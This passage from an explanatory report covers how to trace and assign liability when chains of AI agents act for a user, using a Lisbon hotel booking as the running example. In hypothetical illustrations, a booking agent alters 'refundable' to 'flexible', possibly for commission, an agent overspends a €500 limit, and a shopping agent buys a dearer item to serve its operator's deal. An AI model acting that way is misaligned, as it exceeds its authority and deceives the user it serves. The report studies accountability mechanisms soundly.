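An investigator can see from the "Task" row that "refundable" became "flexible" at the third hand-over, which no invoice would show. Ideally, the sender and the recipient would each keep a copy of every hand-over record, so that comparing the copies would reveal a change to one of them.

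Suppose the booking company's log is deleted, and the companies used only their own reference numbers. The assistant's company has a record of order A-17, which it sent to the booking company. The reservation company has a record of request B-52, which came from the booking company. Only the deleted log connected B-52 with A-17. The guest's name might help in this case, but an agent that buys server space or advertising may leave no such clue.

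If both surviving logs contain LX-7, the investigator can match their entries. The assistant's company sent "refundable" and the reservation company received "flexible", so the wording changed somewhere in between. But nobody can now establish whether the booking agent misread the request, found no refundable rooms, or chose a rate for its higher commission.

### Measuring how much of the chain survives

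Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, propose two measures of how well records identify the parties behind an action. Both count backwards from the agent that acted to the person who started the task, and stop at the first gap. Attribution Completeness (AC) is the share of relevant actions for which the records identify everyone in the chain. Attribution Chain Depth (ACD) is the average number of parties they identify:

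AC = actions with a complete chain ÷ all relevant actions

ACD = parties identified, added up over all relevant actions ÷ all relevant actions

Whoever sets up the audit decides which actions are relevant. Four actions seem relevant in the Lisbon booking. The last column covers the case where the booking company's log is missing and the companies shared no identifier.

| Action | Full chain, counted backwards | Parties identified with all logs | Parties identified without the booking company's log |
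|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant hires booking agent | Assistant, traveller | 2 | 2 |
| Booking agent requests a room | Booking agent, assistant, traveller | 3 | 1 |
| Reservation agent books the room | Reservation agent, booking agent, assistant, traveller | 4 | 2 |
| Reservation agent charges the card | Reservation agent, booking agent, assistant, traveller | 4 | 2 |

With all the logs, AC is 4/4, or 100%, and ACD is 13/4, or 3.25. Without the booking company's log, AC falls to 1/4, or 25%, and ACD to 7/4, or 1.75. Losing one of the three logs means that three of the four actions can no longer be traced to the traveller. A shared identifier would restore both measures to their original values, but the reason for the change of wording would still be missing. The measures count who took part, so a chain can get a perfect score even when nobody can tell what went wrong.

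Even when an entry exists, it can be of little use. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that records a database query but omits what the agent asked for and what came back. They also note that one missing field can make a whole class of rules impossible to check. Suppose the assistant's company requires the traveller's approval for any purchase above €400. If no log has a field for approvals, an auditor can't tell whether the company followed its rule, however many other events it recorded.

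#### How gaps add up

Small gaps become serious in long chains. If a chain has five hand-overs, and each has a 95% chance of being on record independently of the others, the chance that all five are on record is:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

About 77% of chains would then be complete. To raise that to 95%, companies would have to record each hand-over about 99% of the time.

The share of chains with complete records depends on how often gaps occur together. It would be 95% if they always did, for example because one faulty program served the whole chain, but only 75% if no chain had more than one gap. Disputed chains may well be complete less often than average, because a company that has caused a loss has less reason to preserve its records.

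ACD would make the same chains look better. If links fail independently and the agent that acted is always known, an investigator would identify about 5.3 of the six parties on average. But ACD counts back from that agent and stops at the first gap, so every incomplete chain lacks the person who started it, who is usually the one whose authority is in question.

### Identifiers that travel with a task

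Software engineers already use shared identifiers to follow a request through many programs. Under Trace Context, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, the first program creates a random trace number and sends it with its request. Each later program passes on the same trace number with a new number for its own step. Engineers can then collect the logs, group the entries by trace number, and rebuild the order of the steps.

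Companies use this widely within their own systems. It works less well between companies, because the standard lets a company start a new trace when a request arrives from outside, and many have security reasons to do so. A trace number also doesn't prove who sent it. The booking company could copy LX-7 onto an unrelated request, by mistake or on purpose, and the logs would appear to match. Still, once advertising companies had handed over their logs, matching the records depended almost entirely on having a shared identifier, so this is probably the easiest improvement available.

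### Access tokens that name successive agents

A number alone can't prove that an agent has permission to act. Many online services use OAuth, a standard under which an authorisation server issues an access token, a small file that a service accepts as evidence that a user has granted access. OAuth is designed for cases where the user is present and one application calls one service, but agents often act long after the user has left and call several services in one task. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, explains that companies that apply OAuth unchanged tend to either let the agent reuse the user's own token or give it a permanent key with broad access. A service that receives the user's token can't tell the agent from the user, and one that receives the permanent key can't tell whose task the agent is doing.

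An extension called token exchange, which the IETF, the internet's main technical standards body, published as RFC 8693, can keep the two apart. When the booking agent needs to call the reservation agent, it sends the authorisation server the token it received from the assistant, along with proof of its own identity. The server replies with a new token that names the traveller as the subject and, in a field called "act", the booking company as the current actor. The assistant's company, which acted earlier, appears in a second "act" field nested within the first:

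```
"sub": "traveller",
"act": {
  "sub": "booking.example",
  "act": { "sub": "assistant.example" }
}
```

Each further exchange can add another layer, with the earliest actor nested most deeply.

Under the standard, a service that receives the token must base its access decision on the user, the current actor and the token's own terms. Earlier actors are "informational only". If the reservation company had banned the assistant's company for fraud, it would not be permitted to refuse the token solely because a nested entry named that company. The nested entries also identify actors without recording when each hand-over happened or what limits applied to it. Tokens can be very short-lived (one in the standard's examples lasts a minute), so they help an investigation only if somebody logs them.

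RFC 8693 also does not specify how a series of companies should preserve the chain. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, note that when A calls B, B calls C and C calls D, each exchange can be valid while the path as a whole has no standard form. They propose adding an identifier that the authorisation server creates at the start and every later token keeps. Companies can then rely on the server alone to vouch for the chain, or also have each actor sign its own step.

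In this proposal, an agent joins the chain only when it acts towards another agent. The reservation agent charged the card but passed the task to nobody, so it would not appear. An optional signed acknowledgement can record it, by showing that the recipient accepted responsibility for the hand-over. The acknowledgement would be worth making compulsory for agents that spend money.

The proposal is a draft due to expire on 17 December 2026, since drafts of this kind lapse after six months unless renewed. An earlier version, the IETF's *SPICE-ACTOR-CHAINS* (2026), names two protocols that agents already use, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for calling tools and Agent2Agent (A2A) for dealing with other agents. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes separate rules for naming actors. In April 2026, *AI Identity* found no production-ready standard that let every service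 in a chain verify the chain back to the original person.

### Signed delegations that expire

Another group of proposals puts the permission itself into a signed chain. The details differ, but for the Lisbon booking the process would go roughly like this:

1. The traveller signs an entry that lets the assistant spend up to €600 on a hotel until midnight.
2. The assistant's company adds a signed entry that passes the same authority to the booking company. The entry includes a hash of the first one, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone alters the original.
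3. The booking company adds an entry that lets the reservation company spend up to €500 until 11:00, with a hash of the second entry.
4. Before booking, the reservation company checks every signature and hash, and checks that no permission has expired.

In *SentinelAgent* (2026), a design for US government systems, a valid chain begins with a human, the recipient in each entry is the delegator in the next, and each entry after the first contains the hash of the previous one. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) adds that the times must be in order and that nobody may grant more authority than they hold. If the booking company had authorised €700, the reservation company could have rejected the request without asking anyone.

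The same check would miss the change from "refundable" to "flexible" unless the traveller's entry listed refundability as a formal limit. To cover such cases, *SentinelAgent* includes the task's purpose, both as text and as a list of numbers representing its meaning. Software could then compare the purposes at two hand-overs, but two phrases can be close in general meaning and still differ on the one point that costs the traveller €480. For common purchases, a yes-or-no field for refunds would be more reliable.

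Signing seems fast enough not to be a serious obstacle. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes a system that carries signed delegations across MCP and A2A. Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes, so five would take up less than two kilobytes. In a test with several agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the system added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total time, so the whole task must have taken about 2.7 seconds, far longer than an ad auction.

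Prakash also reports that the system rejected all 600 attempted attacks. That is good evidence that it enforces its own rules, but an agent can still use a valid permission foolishly without breaking them.

#### Withdrawing permission

A signed permission stays valid after the signer changes her mind. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company lowered its purchasing agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 while the agent was still negotiating. If the agent had held a signed $20,000 delegation, the supplier would have had even more reason to think the sale was authorised.

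The permission can expire early, which forces the agent to ask again, or a supplier can check a revocation list to see whether the company has cancelled it. The choice affects how much the system depends on a network connection. *HDP* (2026), short for Human Delegation Provenance, carries the whole chain in one token that anyone can verify offline, but a supplier working offline can't learn of a cancellation made five minutes ago. For a large purchase, it seems reasonable to require both a short expiry and a fresh check just before the agent commits the money.

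#### Who holds the key

A signature shows that a particular key was used, but not who was operating the agent or which program was running. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tries to connect the key, the person and the program. The agent checks its owner's biometric data, such as a fingerprint, on the owner's device. A blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter, holds a public record linking the agent to a verified person. When the agent deals with a stranger, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the stranger confirm that the program now running is the registered one without seeing its code.

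Lin and colleagues want every agent to answer to a person or organisation. They argue that agents should not bear responsibility themselves, because AI systems have no legal status. Their scheme would do more than a registry that checks only whether a company controls a web domain. They have built a prototype, but the scheme is harder to apply when an agent's program does little more than send each question to a model on another company's servers, because that model could change while the registered program stayed the same.

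Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, address that kind of substitution. They propose combining a fingerprint of the model, measurements of how the agent behaves over time, an identifier the agent controls with its own key, and a time-limited delegation from a human. A change in behaviour could reveal that someone had swapped the model, but this check would presumably also raise false alarms, because an agent can behave differently when its tasks change. Neither scheme needs a central authority to issue identities, although someone still has to verify that the person at the end of the chain is real.

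### Signed purchase mandates

Payments need especially clear evidence, since a bank may have to decide whether its customer authorised a purchase. The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, uses signed statements called mandates. If the traveller is present, the seller signs the contents and price of the basket, and the traveller signs her approval. If she is away, she signs conditions in advance, such as a maximum price and an expiry time, and the agent may buy only if they are met. A further mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the customer was present.

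In the Lisbon case, her advance mandate would include the term "refundable" and the seller's signed basket would include "non-refundable", so anyone who held both could see the conflict without any of the three companies' internal logs. This works only if the basket includes the cancellation terms, so the choice of fields matters as much here as the signatures.

Google published the protocol as an open specification with the support of more than 60 companies, but that doesn't mean shops use it every day. Mastercard's service in Australia, which shows the shop and the banks that an agent made a purchase, is closer to everyday use.

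### Logs that reveal changes

These tokens and mandates need safe storage. Nian and colleagues rank logs on four levels. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries. At level 2, each entry contains a hash of the one before, so altering an entry breaks every later link. At level 3, entries also carry signatures, and outsiders can verify the log without relying on the system that produced it.

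Even a signed log gives limited protection against tampering by its owner. A booking company that holds its own signing key could rewrite the entry about the Lisbon room, recalculate all the later hashes and sign everything again. If the company sent its latest hash to an outside party every hour, a rewritten log would no longer match the hashes that party had already received. Timing matters because a signature added to an old log today doesn't show whether someone changed the log before then.

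The technology is well established, but few agent systems use it. Nian and colleagues surveyed approaches to safety, monitoring and accountability and found only two that protected their records in this way. Their own tool, Aegis, intercepts an agent's calls to other software, checks them against a set of rules and writes a signed, hash-linked entry. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model usually takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. It also wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Aegis records which agent made a call much better than who delegated to that agent, so a company could use it and still score poorly on AC.

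| Mechanism | What it adds | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared trace identifiers | A link between entries in different logs | Widely used within companies |
| Nested actor tokens | The names of earlier agents | Published standard, but the rules for preserving a whole chain are drafts |
| Signed delegation chains | Proof of who granted which authority | Proposals and prototypes |
| Purchase mandates | Proof of what the buyer and seller approved | Published specification |
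| Tamper-evident logs | Evidence of later changes | Established technology, rare in agent systems |

An investigator can sometimes trace a little of the chain without logs. Nian and colleagues describe a method that slightly adjusts each agent's word choices as it writes, leaving a statistical pattern that someone with the right key can detect. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text to the correct agent. In a harder test, with all agent identifiers removed, it scored 22% to 24%, while other methods scored at most about 4%. The method works only on text, so it can't be applied to the reservation and card payment at the end of the Lisbon booking.

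### Arranging access before anything goes wrong

Much of the difficulty in PwC's first ad audit was getting access to records that already existed, which is a reason not to treat traceability as mainly a problem of cryptography. The second audit went better after the industry agreed on a permission letter and a list of data fields.

Agent companies could use their contracts to set out when records must be released and what the fields in them mean. The assistant's company can't demand records from the reservation company directly, but it can require the booking company to release its own hand-over records within, say, ten days of a complaint, and to impose the same duty on anyone it hires. The contract would also have to define the fields, so that "refundable", for example, comes with a deadline and any fee.

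Retention periods need to match as well. If the assistant's company keeps its logs for a year, the reservation company for six months and the booking company for 30 days, an investigator can count on a complete chain for only 30 days. The traveller might book in January for a stay in September and not discover the mistake until she tries to cancel in August. It would make more sense to start the clock when the stay ends than when the agent makes the booking. A company that has received a complaint should stop deleting the relevant records immediately. (What a court should presume when records are missing is a question for liability law.)

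A neutral party also has to join the companies' logs. TAG TrustNet does this for advertising. An equivalent for agents could work with only the task identifiers, the names of the parties, the times and a hash of each message. In a dispute, each company would release the original message, and the neutral party would check it against the hash. Companies would have to add random characters to short messages before hashing them, because otherwise someone could easily guess a message and confirm the guess against the hash. But Nian and colleagues list as an open problem how several companies that each hold part of a record could support a joint finding without any one of them holding all of it.

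The neutral party could also run regular tests, picking 100 completed tasks at random each month and trying to trace each one back to a person. This would produce a match rate for agents, like the one PwC calculated for ads, and expose incompatible formats before anyone lost money. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet fully audited even one deployed system.

### Objections to keeping these records

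Privacy is the most serious objection. Even a task identifier lets companies connect information they used to hold separately. Using a new random identifier for each task reduces the danger, because nobody can use it to follow the traveller from one trip to the next. The IETF standard advises including as little data as possible in a token, which may mean giving the user a pseudonym. But somebody must then be able to link the pseudonym to a person when there is a good reason, and that link needs its own protection. Nian and colleagues admit they have not shown which privacy methods would leave a record good enough for an audit.

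Trade secrets create a similar conflict. If the assistant's company learns which supplier the booking company uses, it may go to the supplier directly next time. Prasad and colleagues would let companies disclose the full chain, a selected part of it or only the current actor. This is a sensible compromise as long as a complete copy exists somewhere. If the booking company can hide its supplier from the neutral party too, nobody can trace the chain past the booking company.

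Signing and checking records adds little measured overhead, and storage and staff time are probably larger burdens. A full log may include every document an agent read and every offer it rejected. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter controls on actions that are hard to undo, such as sending an email or making a trade, than on those that are easy to undo, such as drafting an email. Companies could use the same distinction to decide how much to record.

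As with signed ad requests, none of these mechanisms guarantees that a statement is true, so records are most convincing when they come from parties with different interests. The booking company could sign an entry saying that no refundable rooms were available when there were twenty. The reservation company's copy of the reservation agent's reply would expose the lie. But if both companies profited from the expensive room, they might both falsify their records, and an investigator would need a third source, such as the hotel's own booking system.

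Finally, a log can show that the booking agent chose a flexible rate but not why, and the model's written reasoning is not always reliable. A company could also keep the list of rooms the agent saw, the version of the model and its settings, so that investigators could run the choice again many times. If the agent picked the wrong kind of room in nine runs out of ten, the fault would probably lie in the system or its instructions. If it did so once in a thousand runs, investigators would look harder for something unusual about that day. The traveller doesn't need any of this to show that the room was not what she had asked for.

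### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include many systems used in areas such as hiring and credit (Annex III) and safety components of certain regulated products (Annex I). Agents that book hotels or buy advertising would not normally qualify.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the basic rule that a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. The article lists specific contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result. It doesn't mention a delegator, a chain of agents or a shared identifier. A company could comply fully and still have logs that nobody can join to its partners'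 logs.

As enacted in 2024, Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, that period must be at least six months unless another law sets a different one. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for organisations that use such systems, according to the guide *Record keeping*. Six months could be too short for a rejected job applicant who learns in the seventh month that software had screened her out. Keeping logs longer can conflict with privacy, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that EU data protection law still applies to personal data that companies process under the Act.

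None of these duties is in force yet. A regulation of 8 July 2026 (published on EUR-Lex) postponed all three articles to 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

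The same regulation lets the EU's AI Office order a company to retain any data the office needs to check compliance with the Act. This power covers systems whose provider also developed the underlying AI model, among others. It would have been useful in the Xandr case, where the company deleted records during an investigation. However, such an order doesn't help if a company has already deleted a log or never kept one.

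The United States has approached the subject through voluntary standards. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry standards, open protocols and research on agent security and identity. In a related concept paper, NIST asked how organisations should identify agents, authorise them and record what they do. NIST used these documents to open a consultation, and they did not set a logging format or require logs.

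## Liability rules for chains of agents

Complete records can prove that an agent broke the traveller's instructions, but she recovers nothing unless some company has to pay. Tomašev and colleagues propose liability firebreaks to address the accountability vacuum they see in long chains. These are points, fixed in advance by contract, where an agent would have to either accept full liability for everything further along the chain or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. They want the strictest firebreaks before acts that are hard to undo, so one clearly belongs before a non-refundable purchase.

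### Accept the liability or stop

In practice, an agent can accept liability only if its operator has promised to pay. The assistant's company, for example, would promise the traveller a refund if any agent along the chain broke her instructions. The contract would have to state which instructions it covers, how much she can claim and how long she has to do so. The operator would also need to limit how much liability its agent can take on, much as a firm limits what an employee may sign for.

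Tomašev and colleagues call this liability "non-transitive", which presumably means that the operator cannot tell the traveller to recover her money from a subcontractor. The operator could still make its own claim against the subcontractor.

If the booking company accepted full liability and then went bankrupt, the traveller would get nothing. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose that whoever takes on a task should deposit a bond with a neutral holder before starting. The holder returns the bond unless the delegator challenges the work within a set period and puts up a matching bond. If that happens, a panel of human experts or AI agents can decide who gets the money.

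This suits businesses better than travellers. Someone who has just lost €1,500 would have to put up more money to complain, unless the assistant's company did it for her. She might also discover the mistake months later, after a 30-day challenge period had ended, and then only the agent's reputation would suffer. A longer period would lock up more money. A company with 300 open bookings and a €2,000 bond on each would have €600,000 it couldn't use.

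Insurance would tie up less money. Tomašev and colleagues want insurers to protect people against damage that other safeguards fail to prevent, but they do not say what a policy would cover.

Contracts need different terms when agents stop to ask for approval. If the only room left costs four times the traveller's limit, the reservation agent's request has to pass back through the booking company and the assistant to her phone, and the hotel has to hold the room while she decides. The contracts should therefore state how long an offer stays open and what happens if she doesn't answer. The safe default is not to book the room. Operators take on less risk this way and so need less insurance, though they would still need cover for an agent that should have stopped and didn't.

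The responsible person's approval must also reflect a real decision. People tire of constant requests, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that companies may keep a person in the chain mainly to absorb the blame. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a design for holding agents to legal limits that would show the responsible person the exact act the agent will carry out and give the agent no control over the approval channel. But if she approved without reading, the approval would still count as her own, as a signature does.

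That seems fair for a purchasing manager, but much less fair for a traveller on her fortieth request of the day. If companies could choose freely between the two options, they might send her requests mainly to avoid paying refunds. A request would be harder to abuse if it had to state the change plainly, for example "€2,000 instead of your €500 limit, no refund".

### One bad booking under four rules

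Suppose no firebreak exists, and the traveller tells her assistant to spend at most €500. The assistant hires the booking agent, the booking agent hires the reservation agent, and the reservation agent charges her card €2,000 for a non-refundable room. The booking company then goes bankrupt. She stays in the room, which was worth €500 to her, and the hotel keeps the €2,000 because it supplied what it sold, which leaves a €1,500 loss that someone has to bear.

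The table shows who bears that loss in three versions of the case. In the first, records prove that the booking agent left out the limit. In the second, they prove that the reservation agent received the limit and ignored it. In the third, the logs are missing, so nobody can prove which agent was at fault.

| Rule | Booking agent left out the limit | Reservation agent ignored the limit | Nobody can prove which |
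|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential liability | Traveller €1,500 | Traveller €1,500 | Traveller €1,500 |
| Full liability of the first operator | Assistant's company €1,500 | Assistant's company €1,500 | Assistant's company €1,500 |
| Joint and several liability | Assistant's company €750, reservation company €750 | Reservation company €1,500 | Assistant's company €750, reservation company €750 |
| Liability by proven fault | Traveller €1,500 | Reservation company €1,500 | Traveller €1,500 |

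The figures exclude legal costs and assume that nobody recovers anything from the bankruptcy and that the assistant's company did nothing wrong. Under joint and several liability, the two surviving companies split the loss equally unless one can prove that the other was at fault. Under the fault rule, the traveller can sue a company she has no contract with, though many legal systems would make this difficult when the loss is purely financial.

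In advertising, sequential liability is a rule about paying suppliers. Applied to compensation, it means that each company owes only what it has recovered from the next company in the chain. The assistant's company recovers nothing from the bankrupt booking company, so it owes the traveller nothing. Even if the reservation company was at fault and had to pay, its money would go to the booking company's creditors. The traveller is in the same position as the publishers that MediaMath left unpaid.

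Full liability of the first operator is the first kind of firebreak, placed at the start of the chain. In all three versions, the traveller gets her €1,500 from the assistant's company, the only one she chose. The assistant's company chose the booking company, so it has a reason to check the booking company's finances or ask for a bond. It loses €1,500 even when the reservation company was provably at fault, because it has no contract with them. It could avoid this loss by requiring the booking company to hire only subcontractors that accept direct claims from the assistant's company.

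Joint and several liability, which European data protection law applies to joint controllers, also compensates her every time. Its weakness is that, in the first version, the reservation company pays €750 although it followed the instructions it received. One could reply that the reservation company chose to deal with a company close to failing. This argument is stronger against a large reservation company than against a tiny one that earned 50 cents from the booking.

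Liability by proven fault compensates the traveller in only one of the three versions, though it seems the fairest rule. It can also fail when the records are perfect. *RAILS* (2026), which proposes a clearing system for agents' transactions, gives an example from freight. An agent that must book capacity under a fee ceiling hires a broker agent, which hires a carrier's agent. If the company supplying the capacity performs exactly as agreed, the fault must lie somewhere in the delegation. *RAILS* would judge each agent on its own work, on whom it hired, and on the terms of hire.

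*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) draws on company law for cases where no single agent is fully responsible. A firm is liable as one legal entity for what its employees do together, and the paper suggests creating something similar for groups of agents. This is simple when one company runs the whole group. Three separate companies would have to form such an entity voluntarily or be forced to. Joint and several liability gives the traveller much the same protection without a new entity.

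#### Which rules reward good records

Full liability of the first operator and joint and several liability both compensate the traveller without logs of the messages between the agents. She still has to prove that she set a €500 limit. The evidence is in her conversation with the assistant, which may be stored only on the servers of the company that would have to pay her. A signed copy on her own phone would help her prove the limit.

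None of the four rules gives every company a reason to keep good records. Suppose the reservation agent ignored the limit. If the evidence disappears, the reservation company saves €1,500 under the fault rule and €750 under joint and several liability. Under joint and several liability, the assistant's company benefits if the evidence survives, because proof of the reservation company's fault saves it €750. Under sequential liability, better logs do not change the outcome.

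Presuming that a company is at fault if it cannot produce its own records could correct this. The reservation company would then owe €1,500 whether its log proved the mistake or was missing. The presumption would not help the traveller if the missing log belonged to the bankrupt booking company. The best combination is probably to make the first operator pay the user, and then use the presumption to decide which companies must reimburse it.

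*Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic study of agents that act for users on other companies' platforms, suggests assigning responsibility to whoever can best prevent, monitor or control a risk, much as with ad platforms that could have vetted a website. An agent's provider would be responsible for acts that exceed the user's permission and for failing to keep required logs. The study offers this as a useful principle and does not derive it from its economic model.

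In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) argues instead that whoever receives a service is responsible for accepting it. An agent's owner is therefore responsible when its agent acts on another system's bad output, and must protect the user from harm. But Burgess also gives the user final responsibility for choosing to use the chain, and accepts that terms and conditions can transfer much of the risk to her. The traveller could then bear the €1,500 loss under terms she never read.

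### When an automated purchase binds someone

Before dividing the loss, a court may have to decide whether the traveller owed the hotel €2,000 at all. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, provided that the agent's act is legally attributable to the person it would bind. In a chain with three operators, the parties would first dispute whether that condition was met.

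The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, addressed attribution in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. A model law is a template that takes effect only in countries that enact it. Article 5 prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because no person reviewed the automated system's actions. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for deciding to whom the system's action is attributed. If they haven't agreed on one, the action is attributed to the person who used the system to perform it.

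UNCITRAL's guide lists factors for identifying that person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. Under these factors, the €2,000 booking could be attributed to the reservation company. The guide leaves agency law in place, so a court could still ask whether the reservation company was acting for the traveller. Attribution is separate from liability, so the traveller would keep any claim she has against the companies that supplied the agents.

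An unexpected result does not prevent attribution. But under Article 8, which countries can leave out, the other party cannot rely on an act if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it.

If €2,000 is the hotel's normal price for three nights, the hotel has no reason to suspect a mistake, and the traveller would probably not meet the second condition. If similar rooms cost €400, or if the booking request included her €500 limit, the hotel should have noticed the mistake. Passing the spending limit along with the task can therefore protect her legally as well as help an investigator.

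Businesses can settle some of this in their contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) builds on the model law with standard terms written for the European Law Institute. The May 2026 version is a working draft that the institute has not approved.

### What agency law adds and lacks

Courts have long dealt with people who buy things for others. Riedl and Desai (2025) explain in *AI Agents and the Law* that a human agent has the authority the principal gave, plus whatever authority the agent can reasonably understand to be necessary for the task. An agent told to spend up to $100 on a delivery may choose the carrier. If the agent spends $150 without the authority to do so, the agent owes the principal the extra $50. By the same rule, a human travel agent who made a €2,000 booking despite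 a €500 limit would owe the traveller €1,500.

Agency law also protects the seller. Under the rule of apparent authority, if the principal has given the agent signs of authority, such as a job title or a purchase order, the seller can hold the principal to the deal even when the agent exceeded its instructions. A stored card number might have the same effect for software, but a signed permission that displays a €500 limit should not.

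A human agent also vouches for their own authority to make a deal, and a seller who loses money because the agent had none can sue the agent. If the agent never reveals that they are acting for a principal, the seller can treat the agent as the buyer. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that without these protections, a principal could keep the profitable deals and disown the bad ones, and sellers would stop dealing with agents.

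Much of this depends on being able to sue the agent, which is impossible when the agent is software. Riedl and Desai point out that programs don't face the financial and even criminal penalties that human agents do. A court could instead treat the company that operates the software as the legal agent, but the company's terms may deny that role. In that case the traveller is bound to the hotel and has no agent to pay her back.

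Loyalty is even harder to enforce. Riedl and Desai imagine a shopping agent that finds the same item for $425 and $450, and buys the more expensive one because its operator has a deal with that seller. A human agent could not lawfully do this. The user stays within her budget and may never learn that the cheaper offer existed, so she has little reason to complain.

Courts have begun to answer simpler versions of these questions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot promised him a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed, a case Riedl and Desai mention. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about software that screens job applicants, a US federal judge ruled in 2024 that the claim could proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers'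 agent. In May 2025 she let older applicants pursue their age discrimination claims together, but did not decide whether Workday was liable. In both cases the claimants had one obvious company to pursue, which the traveller may not have.

Riedl and Desai note that a card company can often reverse a purchase if the customer believes the agent exceeded its authority. They see this as a reason to think existing payment systems can handle many mistakes by agents.

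Banks have been less reassuring about agents that log in as the customer. JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details would bear the resulting losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). By late November, Citi and Bank of America had also warned customers that they could be liable for agents' mistakes, according to Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026). These warnings concern access to bank accounts, so they do not settle what happens to a disputed card payment. But they give the traveller a reason to pay by a method that shows an agent was involved and enforces her limit.

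### Defective software in the European Union

The European Union's 2024 *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) treats software, including software used over the internet, as a product, and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless. The directive covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026.

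The directive would not help the traveller recover her €1,500. It covers death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the loss of data that the victim does not use professionally. According to its recitals, a purely financial loss is not enough by itself. Only individuals can claim, so the directive also would not help a company whose purchasing agent overspent.

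Suppose instead that her assistant hires an agent to tidy her online storage, and that agent deletes her family photos. Recovering them costs €600. The directive covers this kind of loss, though she could not claim recovery costs if a free backup existed. She has to prove that she suffered the damage, that the software was defective, and that the defect caused the damage.

The rules on evidence make this easier:

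1. She presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible.
2. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. It can protect trade secrets and require a form that she can understand.
3. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. If the damage is of a kind that typically results from such a defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused it.

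The company can try to disprove either presumption. In a post on national versions of the directive, the lawyers Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) note that a defendant may have to compile or classify its evidence, which will be new to many companies. An agent operator that handed over a million unexplained log lines might therefore not meet this requirement.

The presumption against withholding evidence covers only evidence that the defendant has, so a company that never kept a log could argue that it withheld nothing. The traveller would then have to rely on another rule, under which a court presumes a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that the defect or link is likely. The missing log would support her argument that proof was excessively difficult, but she would have to show more than if the company had kept a log and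 refused to hand it over.

#### Defects further along the chain

If several companies are liable for the same damage, the directive makes them jointly and severally liable. A company that pays can seek reimbursement from the others. No contract can remove the victim's rights, so the terms that left the traveller with a loss in the hotel case would have no effect in the photo case.

The assistant's company is liable for a defective component that it integrated itself or allowed someone else to integrate. A storage agent built into the assistant would probably qualify. But a manufacturer does not consent to integration merely by making a connection technically possible. If the assistant found the storage agent on the open internet, its company could argue that it had never approved that agent. The directive would then help users least when the chain is hardest for them to check, at least until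 courts decide what consent means for a product that chooses its own suppliers.

National laws will also differ. By September 2026 only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had written the directive into national law, and another twelve countries had drafts, according to Lanphear and colleagues. The Finnish and Swedish drafts dropped the word "excessive" from the rule on difficulties of proof, which could make the presumption easier to obtain, though the directive may not allow that change.

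A second law, the AI Liability Directive, might have filled some of the gap for financial losses by making it easier to prove fault in claims under national law. The European Commission proposed it in 2022. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough. The AI Act requires some companies to keep logs, but it does not give the traveller a claim for €1,500.

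### Small operators and large platforms

A small operator could not survive unlimited liability for everyone it hires. If the assistant's company earned €5 per booking, the €1,500 loss would equal its income from 300 bookings. The average cost may still be low. If one booking in 10,000 led to such a loss, refunds would average 15 cents per booking.

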